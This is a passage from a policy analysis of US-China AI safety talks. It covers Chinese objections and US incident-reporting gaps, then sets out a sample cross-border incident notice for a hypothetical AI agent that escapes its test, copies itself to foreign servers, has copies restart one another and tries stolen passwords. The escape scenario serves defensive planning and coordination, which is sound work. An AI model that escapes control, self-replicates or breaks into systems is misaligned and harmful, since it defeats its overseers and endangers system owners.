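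Chinese commentators raise a different objection, that Washington may want information without giving much back. Kimmel cites an article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A June commentary in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University notes that while the two countries were restarting their talks, a US House committee advanced a bill to further restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

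The Chinese doubts have some basis even apart from chips. American testers can download many of China's best models and examine them without asking Beijing, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models because their developers keep the weights private. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE. China therefore has more to gain from honest information about the other side's models, and Washington has less reason to offer it.

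Washington may not have all the facts either. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, not the Treasury. If Beijing asked about an American model, Bessent's staff might have to start by calling the company.

### A notice about an escaped agent

A useful warning can be very short. Suppose the Guangzhou company is testing a new agent on a Saturday night. The agent leaves its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in the United States and Germany, and starts looking for other computers it can enter. The company tells CNCERT/CC, which could send its American counterpart a notice like this:

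| Part of the notice | Example | What stays in China |
|---|---|---|
| Event | At about 01:15 Beijing time an AI agent left a test at a Chinese company. Nobody intended this | The company's name and the purpose of the test |
| Certainty | Server logs confirm the escape. The cause is still unknown | The logs |
| Location | The addresses of four rented servers, two of them in Ohio | The layout of the company's own network |
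| Signs | The agent contacts a certain web address every ten minutes. The notice includes a hash of the model file | The model's weights, instructions and training data |
| Behaviour | It tries stolen passwords on remote-access services. There is no known damage | The passwords and their owners' names |
| How to stop it | Disconnect all four servers together, because each copy restarts the others | How the agent was built |
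| Request | Ask the hosting companies to preserve the disks, and confirm receipt within 30 minutes | Nothing |
| Next contact | An update by 06:00 and the duty engineer's phone number | Nothing |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files produce the same code, but nobody can rebuild the file from the code. A hosting company could therefore use the hash to search its servers for copies of the model without receiving the model from China. This would work only for exact copies, since even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The web address in the same row would help find altered copies.

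The notice contains no personal information and transfers no technology, so the data export rules and the new controls should not block it. The state secrets law should not block it either if the company was doing civilian work. Officials might still treat the facts as work secrets, so they would need to approve the list of fields before an emergency. If the agent belonged to the military or a core government agency, the Chinese side would probably send nothing or only the server addresses.

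The notice would be harder to write if the agent were using an undisclosed software flaw. CNCERT/CC could give the technical details to the product's supplier and advise everyone else to switch off the affected function for now. Skilled hackers would learn where to look even from this advice, but the victims would gain more from it than the hackers would, because the agent would already be using the flaw.

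CNCERT/CC could send the first notice before anyone understood the cause, because the American side could disconnect four servers without knowing it. The notice could also leave out the company's name. American investigators would want the name eventually, but if officials had to settle who was to blame before sending the notice, the agent would have several more hours to spread.

American officials could use the same form. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, a notice describing only the behaviour, its signs and how to stop it could have prompted Chinese developers to check their own test environments for the same weakness.
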